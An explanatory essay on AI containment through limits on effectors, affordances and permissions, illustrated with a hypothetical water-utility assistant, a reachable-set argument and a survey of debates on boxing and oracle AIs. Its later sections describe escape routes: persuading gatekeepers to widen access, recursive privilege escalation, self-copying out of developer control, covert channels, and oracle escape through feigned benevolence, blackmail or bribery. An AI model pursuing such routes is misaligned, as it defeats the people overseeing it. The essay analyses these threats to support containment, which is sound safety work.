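# Limiting what AI systems can act on: output channels, actuators and permissions as a containment measure

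## How an AI system's output becomes an effect in the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system produces information, such as a sentence, a number, a picture or a command. This information changes little outside the computer until something else uses it. A person reads the sentence and acts on it, a program carries out the command, or a motor turns by the specified number of degrees. Anything that turns an AI system's output into a change in the world is an *effector*. A physical effector, such as a motor, a valve or a switch, is an *actuator*.

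One approach to making AI safer is to strictly limit these connections by restricting which effectors a system's output can reach and what those effectors will do. It rests on the premise that risk depends on the actions available to a system. Unlike much safety research, it does not try to shape the system's goals or reasoning, and it leaves the system's intelligence unchanged. It belongs to a wider family of measures that researchers call *containment*. Judging it requires knowing how output leads to an effect, a process that involves more people and programs than are obvious at first.

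### The agent loop

*A Legal Definition of AI* (Schuett, 2019) takes its definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. An agent is a software system that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, a term the textbook uses loosely for effectors of every kind. These form a loop in which sensors deliver a reading, the system computes an output from it, an actuator turns the output into a change, and the sensors then read a slightly different world. A thermostat runs this loop with a thermometer and a boiler switch.

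Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit into the loop in a peculiar way, because what they emit is text. To make an agent out of one, developers supply *tools*: functions that ordinary software can run when the model's text calls for them. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation that the maker of Claude publishes for developers, is blunt about the division of labour: the model "never runs anything on its own." The procedure goes like this:

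1. The developer's program sends the model a user's message together with a list of tools. For each tool, the list describes what it does and what form its inputs must take.
2. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a structured request, which names a tool and supplies the inputs.
3. If the output is a request, the program extracts the inputs and runs the operation: a database query, say, or a write to a file.
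4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

The model receives a tool's description and results, but never the code behind it. The same text command to set a pump to 80 percent therefore moves water only if the program behind the tool connects to a real pump rather than a simulator.

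It also matters who runs that program. Most often, the developer's own code does. But Anthropic's servers carry out web searches and a few other operations, and the developer's program usually receives a record of these only after they finish, too late to refuse them.

An AI system's output can pass through many steps before it moves anything. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover on Mars received driving commands that Claude had written, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. NASA describes the AI's part as creating waypoints, fixed coordinates on the ground that the rover must reach in order, without input from human route planners. The two drives covered 456 metres, and before transmitting anything the mission team tested the instructions on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the rover, as Space.com reported in *NASA's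 Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. The engineers could have stopped the drive at any point before they sent the commands, which take about twenty minutes to reach the rover by radio.

### An example: the water utility

A small, hypothetical water utility serves a town of 8,000 people. It has a treatment works, a storage tank on a hill, one main pump that lifts water to the tank, and a handful of operators. The utility installs an assistant made up of a language model and a program that connects the model to four functions. The assistant answers the operators' questions in a chat window, reads the utility's shared mailbox, pays suppliers from the utility's bank account, and adjusts the speed of the main pump.

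A chemical supplier emails an invoice, and the program passes the text of the email to the model. The model outputs a payment request with an account number and an amount, the program forwards it to the bank, and the bank moves the money. When the program next checks the balance, the lower figure becomes part of the model's input. The pump works the same way. A gauge measures the water level in the tank, the model outputs a speed, and a controller converts that number into electric current. The water rises, and the gauge measures the new level.

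An AI system that only answers questions in a chat window, with no connection to machinery, can still have physical effects through the person using it. For example, an operator asks why pressure is low at the north end of town, reads a recommendation to open a certain valve, and walks over and opens it.

These functions also differ in timing. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) lists the timing of inputs and outputs among the properties of AI systems that bear on safety. In a chat, question and answer alternate, however long each takes. A pump controller exchanges readings and commands at regular intervals, so a late command can be wrong. Other systems can send output at any moment, even unprompted. According to the paper, most safety research on systems that learn by trial and error assumes strict alternation, while robots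 and animals take in information and act continuously.

### Capability, affordance and permission

The assistant needs three things before it can pay an invoice, and people usually don't distinguish between them when they talk about what an AI "can do".

A *capability* is something the system can do under ideal conditions, with every resource it needs. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that is available to the system, such as internet access or a connection to a bank. This use of the word comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their colleagues Stix, Hallensleben and others (2025) added the term *permission*, which means an authorisation to use an affordance in a stated way.

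A correct and authorized payment requires capability, affordance and permission, but each can exist without the other two. If the model fills in payment requests perfectly in a test, but nobody has connected it to the bank and the manager has not authorized it to pay anyone, the assistant has only the capability. If the utility runs an older model that garbles account numbers, and a contractor connects the bank's software before the manager has authorized any payments, the assistant has only the affordance. If the manager authorizes payments while the utility still runs the older model and before the contractor has connected the software, the assistant has only a permission, which it cannot use.

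Stix and colleagues illustrate part of this with a social media site. A system may be able to read the site but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

People use "permission" both for instructions given to a model and for rules enforced by the software that carries out its actions, but the two give very different protection. A rule stops an action only if something applies it. If a manager writes in an AI assistant's instructions that it must not pay new suppliers, the connection to the bank will still carry such a payment if the model produces one. If the program that forwards payments rejects every account missing from an approved list, such a payment fails whatever the model produces.

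Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do given any affordances (its *absolute* capabilities) and what it can do now with the affordances it has (its *contextual* capabilities). A model that can browse the web but has no internet connection has the absolute capability to browse but not the contextual one. They also define *reachable* capabilities, which include what the system could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its current situation. In their example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers is given a browser, which it can use to navigate to an online calculator. An audit of what the model could do unaided would have missed this capability, as would an inventory of affordances that listed the browser but not the tools the model could reach through it.

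Sources differ on what counts as a capability and what counts as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, treats a system's components and design as affordances and executing code as a capability, whereas Stix and colleagues class permission to run code as an affordance. Two organisations could therefore sign the same promise to "limit capabilities", and one might retrain a model while the other disconnects a tool.

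### The kinds of effector

The least technical effector is a reader. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sort AI systems by whether they have inputs and outputs, and even the systems with no inputs, which do nothing but write a log or let people watch from outside, give them cause for concern. A program that generates prime numbers could simply get them wrong. An automated philosopher could publish convincing arguments for suicide. (They find something to worry about in a system with neither inputs nor outputs as well, though the worry there, a simulated creature that breaks out of its simulation, is a good deal more remote.)

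An *output channel* is any route by which information leaves an AI system, intended or not. The utility's assistant has an obvious one, the chat window, and a less obvious one, the log file that a technician reads. A channel only carries information, and the technician who changes a setting after reading the log is the effector.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also observe that it can be hard to tell where a system ends, because human thinking and machine assistance blur into each other. An operator who has opened valves on the assistant's advice for a year, and has never known it to be wrong, is in practice part of the system. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) claims that faulty agents with only reasoning tools "can deceive users, but not act themselves". That is true, but these agents can still affect the world through the actions of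 the users they deceive.

Software tools are the effectors that developers add on purpose. Stein's count of them is the largest, covering 177,436 public tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting tools to AI models. Stein sorted them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Action tools made up 36 percent of the tools on offer, but their share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent over the period. Although downloads measure installations, usually by software developers, rather than how often agents call a tool, they still show a clear shift from tools that let models look at things to tools that let them change things.

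The three categories come from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. The report's list of action tools gives a fair picture of what an agent's text can now set off. It includes logins and digital wallets, control of a computer through its screen, running code, calendars and social media accounts, robotic arms and laboratory equipment, telephone calls, and other AI agents.

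Tools differ enormously in breadth. A tool that only transfers a cryptocurrency has one kind of effect, while one that moves a mouse pointer and clicks can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer. By Stein's count, general-purpose tools make up only 14 percent of tools but 45 percent of downloads. They also overlap with narrow ones. ChatGPT, for instance, can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies a password, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies an access key. A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to the possible effects. If the water utility deleted the payment tool but gave the assistant a browser with the bank password saved in it, the assistant could still make payments.

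Payments should be treated separately from other actions, even though they are made through software. Schuett contrasts a virtual assistant that reminds its owner of a friend's birthday with one that buys products, and remarks that the difference is relevant to the law. A purchase can also have physical effects that don't appear in the assistant's list of tools, because other people carry out the work. If the utility's assistant pays a contractor, for example, a crew may dig up a road.

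Schuett defines *physical interaction* as the ability to perceive the physical environment with sensors and manipulate it with effectors. A court could apply this test because a system either has the ability or lacks it. But the test is crude, as Schuett concedes, because an industrial robot and a vending machine both pass. The 2019 text states that only systems with this ability can physically harm people. A later version says that only such systems can *directly* cause physical harm. The added word is needed because the utility's assistant, with its pump control switched off, would fail the test but could still flood a street by recommending the wrong valve. A machine's own strength also doesn't determine how much harm it can do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system could increase its physical impact by using objects around it as tools.

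Output can also go to other AI systems. Developers routinely have one model propose steps towards an answer, for example, and a second evaluate them. The receiving system has effectors of its own. If the chemical supplier's order desk is an AI agent, the reference line on a payment from the utility is input to that agent, which may be able to dispatch lorries.

AI systems also help to build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new Model Context Protocol servers (small programs that package tools for agents) in January 2025 and in 62 percent by February 2026. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would check, among other properties, whether a system can change the number or nature of its own channels and actuators. If it can, its behaviour may become unpredictable, and any inventory of its effectors will be out of date once it changes them.

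### Containment

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define containment as any measure that limits an AI's ability to affect the world enough to keep it from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. They set the threshold this high because they were writing about machines far more intelligent than people in every respect. Without that threshold, containment is any measure that restricts an AI system's ability to affect the rest of the world, a definition that applies to a pump controller as well as a superintelligence.

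Barrett and Baum divide measures for restraining an AI by who imposes them. *Confinement* is a restriction within the AI's own hardware or software, such as allowing it only to answer questions or giving it no connection to the outside. In *AI enforcement*, other AI systems restrain it. The remaining measures are left to the rest of society, and Barrett and Baum do not include them in their model.

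That is a large omission for present-day agents, because most of their effectors belong to someone other than the AI's developer. The utility confines its assistant if it removes the payment function. The bank also contains the assistant if it telephones the manager before paying any new account, though it may well not know that the assistant exists.

A measure can meet the definition even if it does no good. Barrett and Baum mention an argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes be safer, and they reply that an AI kept disconnected in those cases would still count as confined.

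## Does risk depend on available actions or on intelligence?

Restricting an AI system's effectors makes people safer only if the danger depends at least partly on what the system can act on. Supporters of such restrictions hold this belief in two versions, which are easy to confuse.

The *strong claim* is that risk depends only on a system's effectors. On this view, if a system's output can only set a pump's speed between 40 and 80 percent, it makes no difference whether a thermostat or a superintelligence picks the number. The *moderate claim* is that harm requires both ability and access. The system must be capable of the harmful act, if only by accident, and something must carry it out.

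Both claims imply that a system with no effectors, including human readers, is harmless. They differ on what happens when a system that has some access becomes more intelligent. Under the strong claim the risk stays the same, but under the moderate claim it can grow, because a more able system may find uses for the same access that a weaker one would have missed. Suppose the water utility replaces the model behind its assistant with a much better one and leaves the chat window, the mailbox, the bank connection and the pump control as they were. If the strong claim is right, the manager has no need to review the assistant's access after the upgrade.

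### Intelligence and power

The journalist Timothy B. Lee comes closest to the strong claim. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in 2023 in his newsletter Understanding AI, he recommends "physicalism", which means worrying less about the goals of a superintelligent AI and more about keeping humans in control of power plants, factories, military drones and other physical assets. He argues that taking over the world requires manpower, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence, and that a rogue AI would start without those resources. His best example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could drive a new kind of bomb. Szilard couldn't build one himself. Building it took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use it.

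Lee also asked a cybersecurity expert for the most important hacks of physical facilities in the previous 15 years, and the expert named three. One of them, in 2015, cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, until utility workers bypassed the computers. Lee writes that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than an existential threat. A thousandfold increase in damage would be more than a nuisance by ordinary standards, but Lee is comparing it with human extinction. His argument about an AI that sets off a pandemic is less convincing. He says such an AI would still need people to keep its data centres running. That might give a calculating AI a reason to hold back, but it doesn't show that the AI couldn't start a pandemic, and it wouldn't protect against a system that does harm by mistake.

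Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They consider "intelligence" too poorly defined to reason with. In their view, AI's effects depend on *power*, the ability to modify one's environment. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors did, with much the same biology, because of their knowledge, tools and technology.

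They then divide the usual worry into two steps. Rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, so anyone who wants to prevent the outcome must block one of these steps. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about blocking the first step, so they try to make sure that arbitrarily powerful systems will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring much power, partly through *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs.

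This claim is moderate, since capability still starts the chain. It also depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI's help. If that forecast is right, they say, control becomes much more tractable, especially if the concern about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. They describe the alternative, building a "galaxy brain" and keeping it in a box, as "a terrifying prospect". So two of the best-known advocates of restricting power do not claim that restrictions would work at every level of intelligence.

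*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, disputes their forecast, including the part about persuasion, which researchers have since tested in large experiments. It also disputes their separation of power from intelligence. It argues that intelligence is necessary for power, though not sufficient, and that powerful people who are not geniuses hire people with the intelligence they need, such as physicists. An AI system could also hire people, as well as other AIs. Finally, the reply objects to the assumption that a system will have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone lets it near consequential decisions. The US armed forces already use AI widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's best model for "all lawful purposes". This weakens the prediction that people will be cautious, but it doesn't show that access is unimportant,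 since giving AI such access would hardly be alarming if access didn't matter.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in May 2026 that people who worry about AI conflate intelligence with power. He notes that physicists do not run the world and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Heads of government are powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard their authority as legitimate and cooperate with it. One reader answered that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it remembers. Patel's point counts against the idea that intelligence automatically brings power, but it also suggests how an AI system might gain power legitimately, since people tend to give authority and trust to whoever does good work for them.

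In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine three features, namely autonomy, generality and intelligence. He sees little problem with AlphaGo, which is highly capable but only plays the board game Go, or with an auction bot, which is autonomous but only places bids. He thinks systems with two of the features would take major efforts to manage, and he would not allow anyone to build a system with all three. He does not list access as a separate feature, though a system can hardly act autonomously without it.

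### Acting on context, affordances and permissions

Policymakers who want to reduce the risk now can also have a practical reason to work on access. Stix and colleagues write that policy would ideally target the capabilities that make *loss of control* possible, roughly the situation in which people can no longer direct an AI system or stop it. But researchers do not agree on which capabilities those are, what smaller abilities make them up, how they combine, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. AI companies, for example, define their thresholds for AI research differently. Anthropic set one at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind set one at a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, so a model could meet either threshold without meeting the other.

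Stix and colleagues therefore propose to act on three things outside the model:

- The *deployment context* is the use of the system together with the setting in which it runs. An AI that transliterates old documents for a military archive and an AI that helps to aim weapons share a setting, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and if complexity or lack of time would make it likely to cascade. Some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would rule out whatever the benefits.
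- For each *affordance*, whoever deploys the system should ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it could enable, and narrow it as far as is feasible.
- For each *permission*, they should grant the minimum and weigh what they lose in oversight. A system with permission to run any code can do so without its user's knowledge.

They also want people to repeat this review at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

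The framework fits only parts of the water utility well. Drinking water is critical infrastructure, so the assistant works in a high-stakes context when it sets the pump speed, but in a much lower-stakes one when it helps an operator reword a letter. It would take an afternoon to consider every action that the pump control could enable, but doing the same for a web browser is impossible.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* similarly decides how much scrutiny an AI agent needs by grading the actions it can execute on its own. Systems with few such actions can proceed with lighter controls. The paper treats systems with more of them as inherently riskier, particularly when those actions have a significant impact. The impact of the actions matters more than their number. An assistant that can only look things up in ten databases is less worrying than one that can only transfer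 money.

### The reachable-set argument

The case for restricting actions has a mathematical core, which is short enough to give in full. Treat the world as being in one of many possible states at any moment. Let *s* be the state at the start, and let *A* be the system's *action set*, meaning all the actions it can take. Each action leads from one state to another, or to one of several if the outcome is uncertain. The *reachable set*, written Reach(*s*, *A*), contains *s* and every state that some sequence of actions from *A* can bring about. The argument then runs as follows:

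1. The system can bring about harm only if Reach(*s*, *A*) contains a harmful state.
2. Let *B* be a smaller action set that contains only actions from *A*. Any sequence of actions from *B* is also a sequence of actions from *A*, so it cannot lead anywhere new. Reach(*s*, *B*) therefore lies inside Reach(*s*, *A*).
3. Taking actions away can therefore remove harmful states from the reachable set, and can never add one.

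None of these steps depends on how intelligent the system is. Intelligence affects which sequence of actions a system picks, but the reachable set includes the results of every sequence, even those that only a highly intelligent system would find.

A simplified model of the assistant's payments has five states. In *Waiting*, an invoice has arrived. In *Prepared*, a payment to a known supplier is ready to go, and in *Paid*, the supplier has the money. In *Added*, a stranger's account is on the list of payees, and in *Lost*, the stranger has the money. Only *Lost* is harmful. The assistant has four actions. "Prepare" leads from *Waiting* to *Prepared*, "add" from *Waiting* to *Added*, "send" from *Prepared* to *Paid*, and "transfer" from *Added* to *Lost*.

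| Actions the assistant has | States it can reach from *Waiting* | Can it lose the money? |
|---|---|---|
| prepare, send, add, transfer | all five | Yes |
| prepare, send, transfer | *Waiting*, *Prepared*, *Paid* | No |
| prepare, send, add | *Waiting*, *Prepared*, *Paid*, *Added* | No |
| send, transfer | *Waiting* | No |

Removing "add" is enough to protect the money, even with "transfer" still available, because no remaining action leads to the state in which a transfer would do harm. The bottom row is just as safe, but the supplier is never paid.

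Intelligence can change the probability of harm even when the action set is fixed. In the toy case with all four actions available, an assistant that chose at random would lose the money half the time, since only its first choice matters. But if harm required one particular sequence of 20 actions, with ten to choose from at each step, random choice would hit on it about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. A good planner might find it on the first, even though the reachable set is the same for both. The strong claim is therefore false as a general statement about risk. It holds only for action sets from which no harm can follow.

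The argument also doesn't account for value, since a smaller action set rules out good states along with bad ones. Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram Language for programming, ran into this problem. In a conversation with the podcaster Joe Walker, which *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* reproduces, he describes being about to let ChatGPT write code that would run directly on his computer, and thinking, "That's probably a bad idea." The model would in effect control his accounts and email. He saw that it needed constraints but didn't know which ones. If he forbade it to modify any file, it could no longer do much of what he would find useful.

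Removing actions can even cause harm, because the world changes without the system doing anything. Suppose the tank on the hill is about to overflow while the operators are asleep. If the manager has removed the assistant's ability to slow the pump, the assistant cannot prevent the flood. The flood was already possible, so removing the action added nothing to the reachable set, the outcomes the system can bring about, but it made the flood unavoidable.

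### The hidden premise

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) develops a more elaborate version of the reachable set for AI systems built from separate parts. From the list of available tools and abilities, it derives every goal that the parts could achieve together. Removing a tool eliminates the goals that relied on it, and adding one immediately introduces new goals. The derivation is only as good as the current list, and the simple argument above has the same limitation because it assumes that *A* doesn't change.

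Suppose the manager takes away "add" but lets the assistant "ask" for it, which is sensible at a utility that sometimes takes on new suppliers. Asking moves no money, and the table shows that the other three actions cannot lose any. But if the manager says yes, the assistant has "add" again and can reach *Lost* in two steps.

In symbols, write *A*(*t*) for the actions available in state *t*. The argument works only if, for every state *t* that the system can reach, *A*(*t*) contains nothing that was not already in *A*. In words, no permitted action may enlarge the action set, whether directly or through somebody's response to it. (Nor may anybody enlarge it unprompted, like the contractor who connects the bank's software before the manager has authorized any payments.)

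Counting access as part of the state makes the reachable set mathematically correct again. "The assistant may add payees" then becomes a fact about the world that actions can change, like the level in the tank. But to calculate the set, the manager must now know every way in which people and software might respond to everything the assistant can send them. Wolfram doubts that anyone can foresee the consequences of constraints on an AI, because for some processes the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. A proven result in computability theory is that no general method can predict what arbitrary software will do.

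Sharkey and colleagues describe the same gap by distinguishing contextual from reachable capabilities. They imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities may be dangerously large if it can persuade the researchers to give it more ways to act.

Sharkey and colleagues also give a reason to expect ability and access to rise together. Highly capable systems are expensive and therefore worth stealing, and they are more likely than weaker ones to be able to copy themselves out of the developer's control. Either event would give a system access that its developer never intended. Under the moderate claim, ability and access are separate requirements, which suggests that people can limit one while the other rises. If Sharkey and colleagues are right, limiting access is harder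 for the most capable systems, where it matters most.

### Can intelligence acquire effectors?

Many arguments that AI could be catastrophic depend on the claim that intelligence leads to power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a version of this claim as a premise, that superhuman systems might destroy humanity rapidly, or might gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources, which would be more available to them than to the average human. Anyone who thinks limits on access will fail has to defend this premise or a similar one.

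The best-known defence is in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They accept that an AI on computers buried in a dozen metres of concrete, with no one allowed near, would be safe, but it would also be useless. Its builders want new technology from it, so they have to open some channel. Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice. If she is to build things that no human could have invented, she will almost inevitably carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the physical world through her.

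Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people mistake this for an argument about manipulation. They do think a sufficiently smart AI could probably talk its way past a wary gatekeeper, but Alice's case doesn't depend on that, and she might be impossible to fool about anything she understands. The AI doesn't need to gain new actions either. It can only send Alice text throughout, but the states it can reach by doing so include terrible ones. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there are no "hands that can be wielded only for good purposes".

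That claim is too sweeping. If an assistant can only prepare and send payments to known suppliers, it is possible to list every state its actions could lead to, at least in the toy case, and many real machines come close. Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's available actions become more dangerous as the request becomes more ambitious. Nobody can list the states reachable from "invent this for us", because anyone who could would not need the AI. Their argument therefore applies fully to the AI they are writing about, but very little to a pump controller.

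Bill Jackson, a blogger who describes himself as new to control theory, distinguishes two dangers in *Interface-bound agents #2* (2026). An agent with a narrow interface might do great harm through the interface it already has. Or it might use that interface to get a wider one, then a wider one still, and so on. Jackson calls this second possibility the "recursive privilege escalation hypothesis".

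To examine the hypothesis he borrows a standard equation from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems:

*x*(*t*+1) = *Mx*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is a list of numbers that describes the world at time *t*, *M* gives the way the world changes by itself, *u*(*t*) is the agent's command, and *B* represents the actuators, which determine what a command does. All of the agent's cleverness goes into estimating *x* from its sensors and choosing *u*. None of it alters *B*. By Jackson's definition, better actuators require a physical change, such as another robot in the fleet, which the agent must either make itself or get a person to make. (He thinks that cleverer commands could enlarge the reachable set in systems more complicated than this equation. On the usual definition they cannot, because the set already covers every possible series of commands.)

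However, a fixed *B* is less reassuring than it sounds, because very few actuators can sometimes bring a system to any state. For example, a cart on a rail might have a single motor that can change only its speed. Each second, the cart moves by its current speed, and then the motor adds the commanded amount to that speed. Starting from rest at position 0, the commands +6 and −4 leave the cart at position 6 with speed 2 after two seconds. A different pair of commands would produce each other combination of position and speed, so one motor fully controls both. A weaker motor combined with less time would limit the states the cart can reach, so the number of actuators is a poor guide to how narrow an interface is.

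Jackson's reply to the escalation hypothesis is also better suited to physical machines than to software. People would notice a factory robot gaining a second arm because the arm has to be delivered, whereas a software agent can gain an effector when someone changes a setting or shares a password. Jackson also says an agent might widen its interface by convincing a person to do it for that person's own benefit. This involves no deception or break-in, so security measures against intruders would not stop it.

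Lee responds to the objection in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He says we should avoid ceding much power to AI agents in the first place, and argues that least privilege is easier to apply to them than to employees. An employee does many different tasks in a week, and nobody can predict which files each will require, so tight rules get in the way. But a company can make a fresh copy of an agent for every task, give it access only to what that task needs, and delete it afterwards. Lee had been testing Claude Code, a programming agent that could reach only the files in its assigned folder, so it could not read his email even if it went wrong.

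This is a good answer for work that people can divide into small tasks with known requirements, which includes much ordinary office work. A reader replied below the article that isolating an agent works only if the agent cannot hack its way out, and that human approval works only if it cannot persuade people to approve its plans. Lee writes that he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader's suggestion that he should have said so at the start seems fair. Lee defends limits on access for the kinds of agent he expects to exist, not for agents of any level of intelligence.

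### What is left of the two claims

Stix and colleagues acknowledge two long-run weaknesses in their framework. First, society may not want the limits, because a system with less access is less useful, and the economic and strategic rewards for granting more will grow as systems improve. Second, much more advanced systems may persuade or compel people to grant them more access, or get round the limits in ways nobody can now foresee. Both weaknesses undermine the hidden premise that the set of available actions stays fixed.

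Stix and colleagues expect one or the other to happen eventually. The result would be what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if it malfunctioned. The malfunction could be a goal its developers did not intend or an ordinary fault, so solving the problem of AI goals would not remove the danger. Nobody can guarantee that a complicated system will run for its whole working life without a fault. The argument depends heavily on the state of vulnerability arriving eventually, and they offer no probabilities for that, but it does give a reason to treat limits on access as something people must maintain rather than install once.

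A system's intelligence is irrelevant to risk if, and only if, its set of actions cannot grow and every state it can reach through them is acceptable. Some effectors meet both conditions, or nearly do. Free text that people act on and code that runs with access to someone's accounts do not, because nobody can say which states the system could reach through them, and a more capable system will find more of those states.

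The moderate claim holds in general, but ability can help a system obtain access. The manager of the utility with the new model can therefore leave the pump's speed range alone, provided that the model cannot change the range and that no series of speeds within it can overflow the tank. The list of approved payees can also stay if the assistant cannot edit it. The chat window needs a new review even though it hasn't changed, because the operators will be following the advice of a system that understands the waterworks better than they do, and they will probably soon want to let it do more.

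## Systems that may only answer questions

Suppose the manager of the water utility disconnects the new assistant from the mailbox, the bank and the pump, leaving it with only its chat window. The assistant is now an *oracle*, an AI system that may only answer questions.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They feared that a superintelligent system could direct the future according to flawed goals, and getting the goals right had proved harder than expected. They found that even this seemingly more modest approach presents considerable challenges.

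A system that can only answer questions still affects the world through its answers, which is why people want them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box that lets out nothing but answers. They still see several ways a clever oracle could get out, including feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that boxes and similar measures would contain a superintelligence only temporarily at best.

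### The pixel rule

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once argued for stopping at oracles in a post on the forum LessWrong. He proposed a rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI): "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." In 2022 he added a warning that the post is old, contains some errors and doesn't reflect his current thinking, but it remains a clear statement of the argument.

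Byrnes's argument is mostly about enforcement. Outside auditors would have at least a chance of checking whether a machine does anything besides light up a screen. A rule that let AI agents act as long as their impact was low would need a definition of "low", which he expected to be blurry and unenforceable. He also thought that a rogue employee could easily remove the restraints from an agent, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work, though probably not much more.

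*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern, predicts that systems that act will be more useful and more intelligent than systems that only answer. Byrnes replied that some more powerful and less safe design will always tempt people. He argued that they will have to agree at some point not to build it, and that a clear line makes it easier to agree.

The line between answering and acting is not entirely clear. One reader pointed out that an AI that changes pixels also changes the voltages in its transistors, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the brain of whoever is looking at it. The voltages and the field could serve as covert channels, which carry information although nobody designed them to. No rule can remove the effect on the viewer's brain, because producing it is the system's purpose. Byrnes had said that he was presupposing an oracle that always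 gives honest and non-manipulative answers, which is a strong assumption.

Another reply to Byrnes's post quotes a different objection, from Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. Sotala argues that keeping people technically in charge may make little difference, because they may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to check what an AI tells them, especially once it has a good reputation. Acting on its recommendations becomes routine, and challenging them becomes awkward. Officials can also avoid blame for a decision by pointing to the recommendation they followed.

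Sotala's examples involve systems much less capable than an oracle. Schools have fired teachers whom a statistical model classified as underperforming. In some such cases, people had plausible reasons to think a model was wrong but went along with it because they couldn't definitely prove the error. Some military robots detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot and shoot where it points, giving it a gun would change little except who pulls the trigger. These cases don't show how common such deference is, but they resemble that of the operator who has opened valves on the assistant's advice for a year. For that operator, the pixel rule adds little more than a few minutes' walk between the AI's output and the valve.

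### Answers from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design oracles that would be safe under pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that can say anything will therefore give that answer.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* cannot, because the answer is not available:

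1. People draw up a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the oracle's release. If they want free text, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.
2. The oracle chooses one answer from the list.
3. People act on the answer, see what happens and give the oracle a reward.
4. The episode ends. The oracle's choice must depend only on this reward, with no regard for later questions.

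For instance, the list could contain 16 companies, and the question could be which company's shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

*R* = (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of companies on the list and *r* is the rank that the chosen company turns out to achieve. Picking the best of the 16 earns 15/15, or 1. Picking the fourth best earns 12/15, or 0.8, and picking the worst earns nothing.

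This is the reachable-set argument applied to words, so the oracle's intelligence doesn't matter. But the design depends on people recognizing dangerous answers when they write the list, and on the reward ending with each question. If the reward covered many questions, the oracle could increase its reward by giving answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

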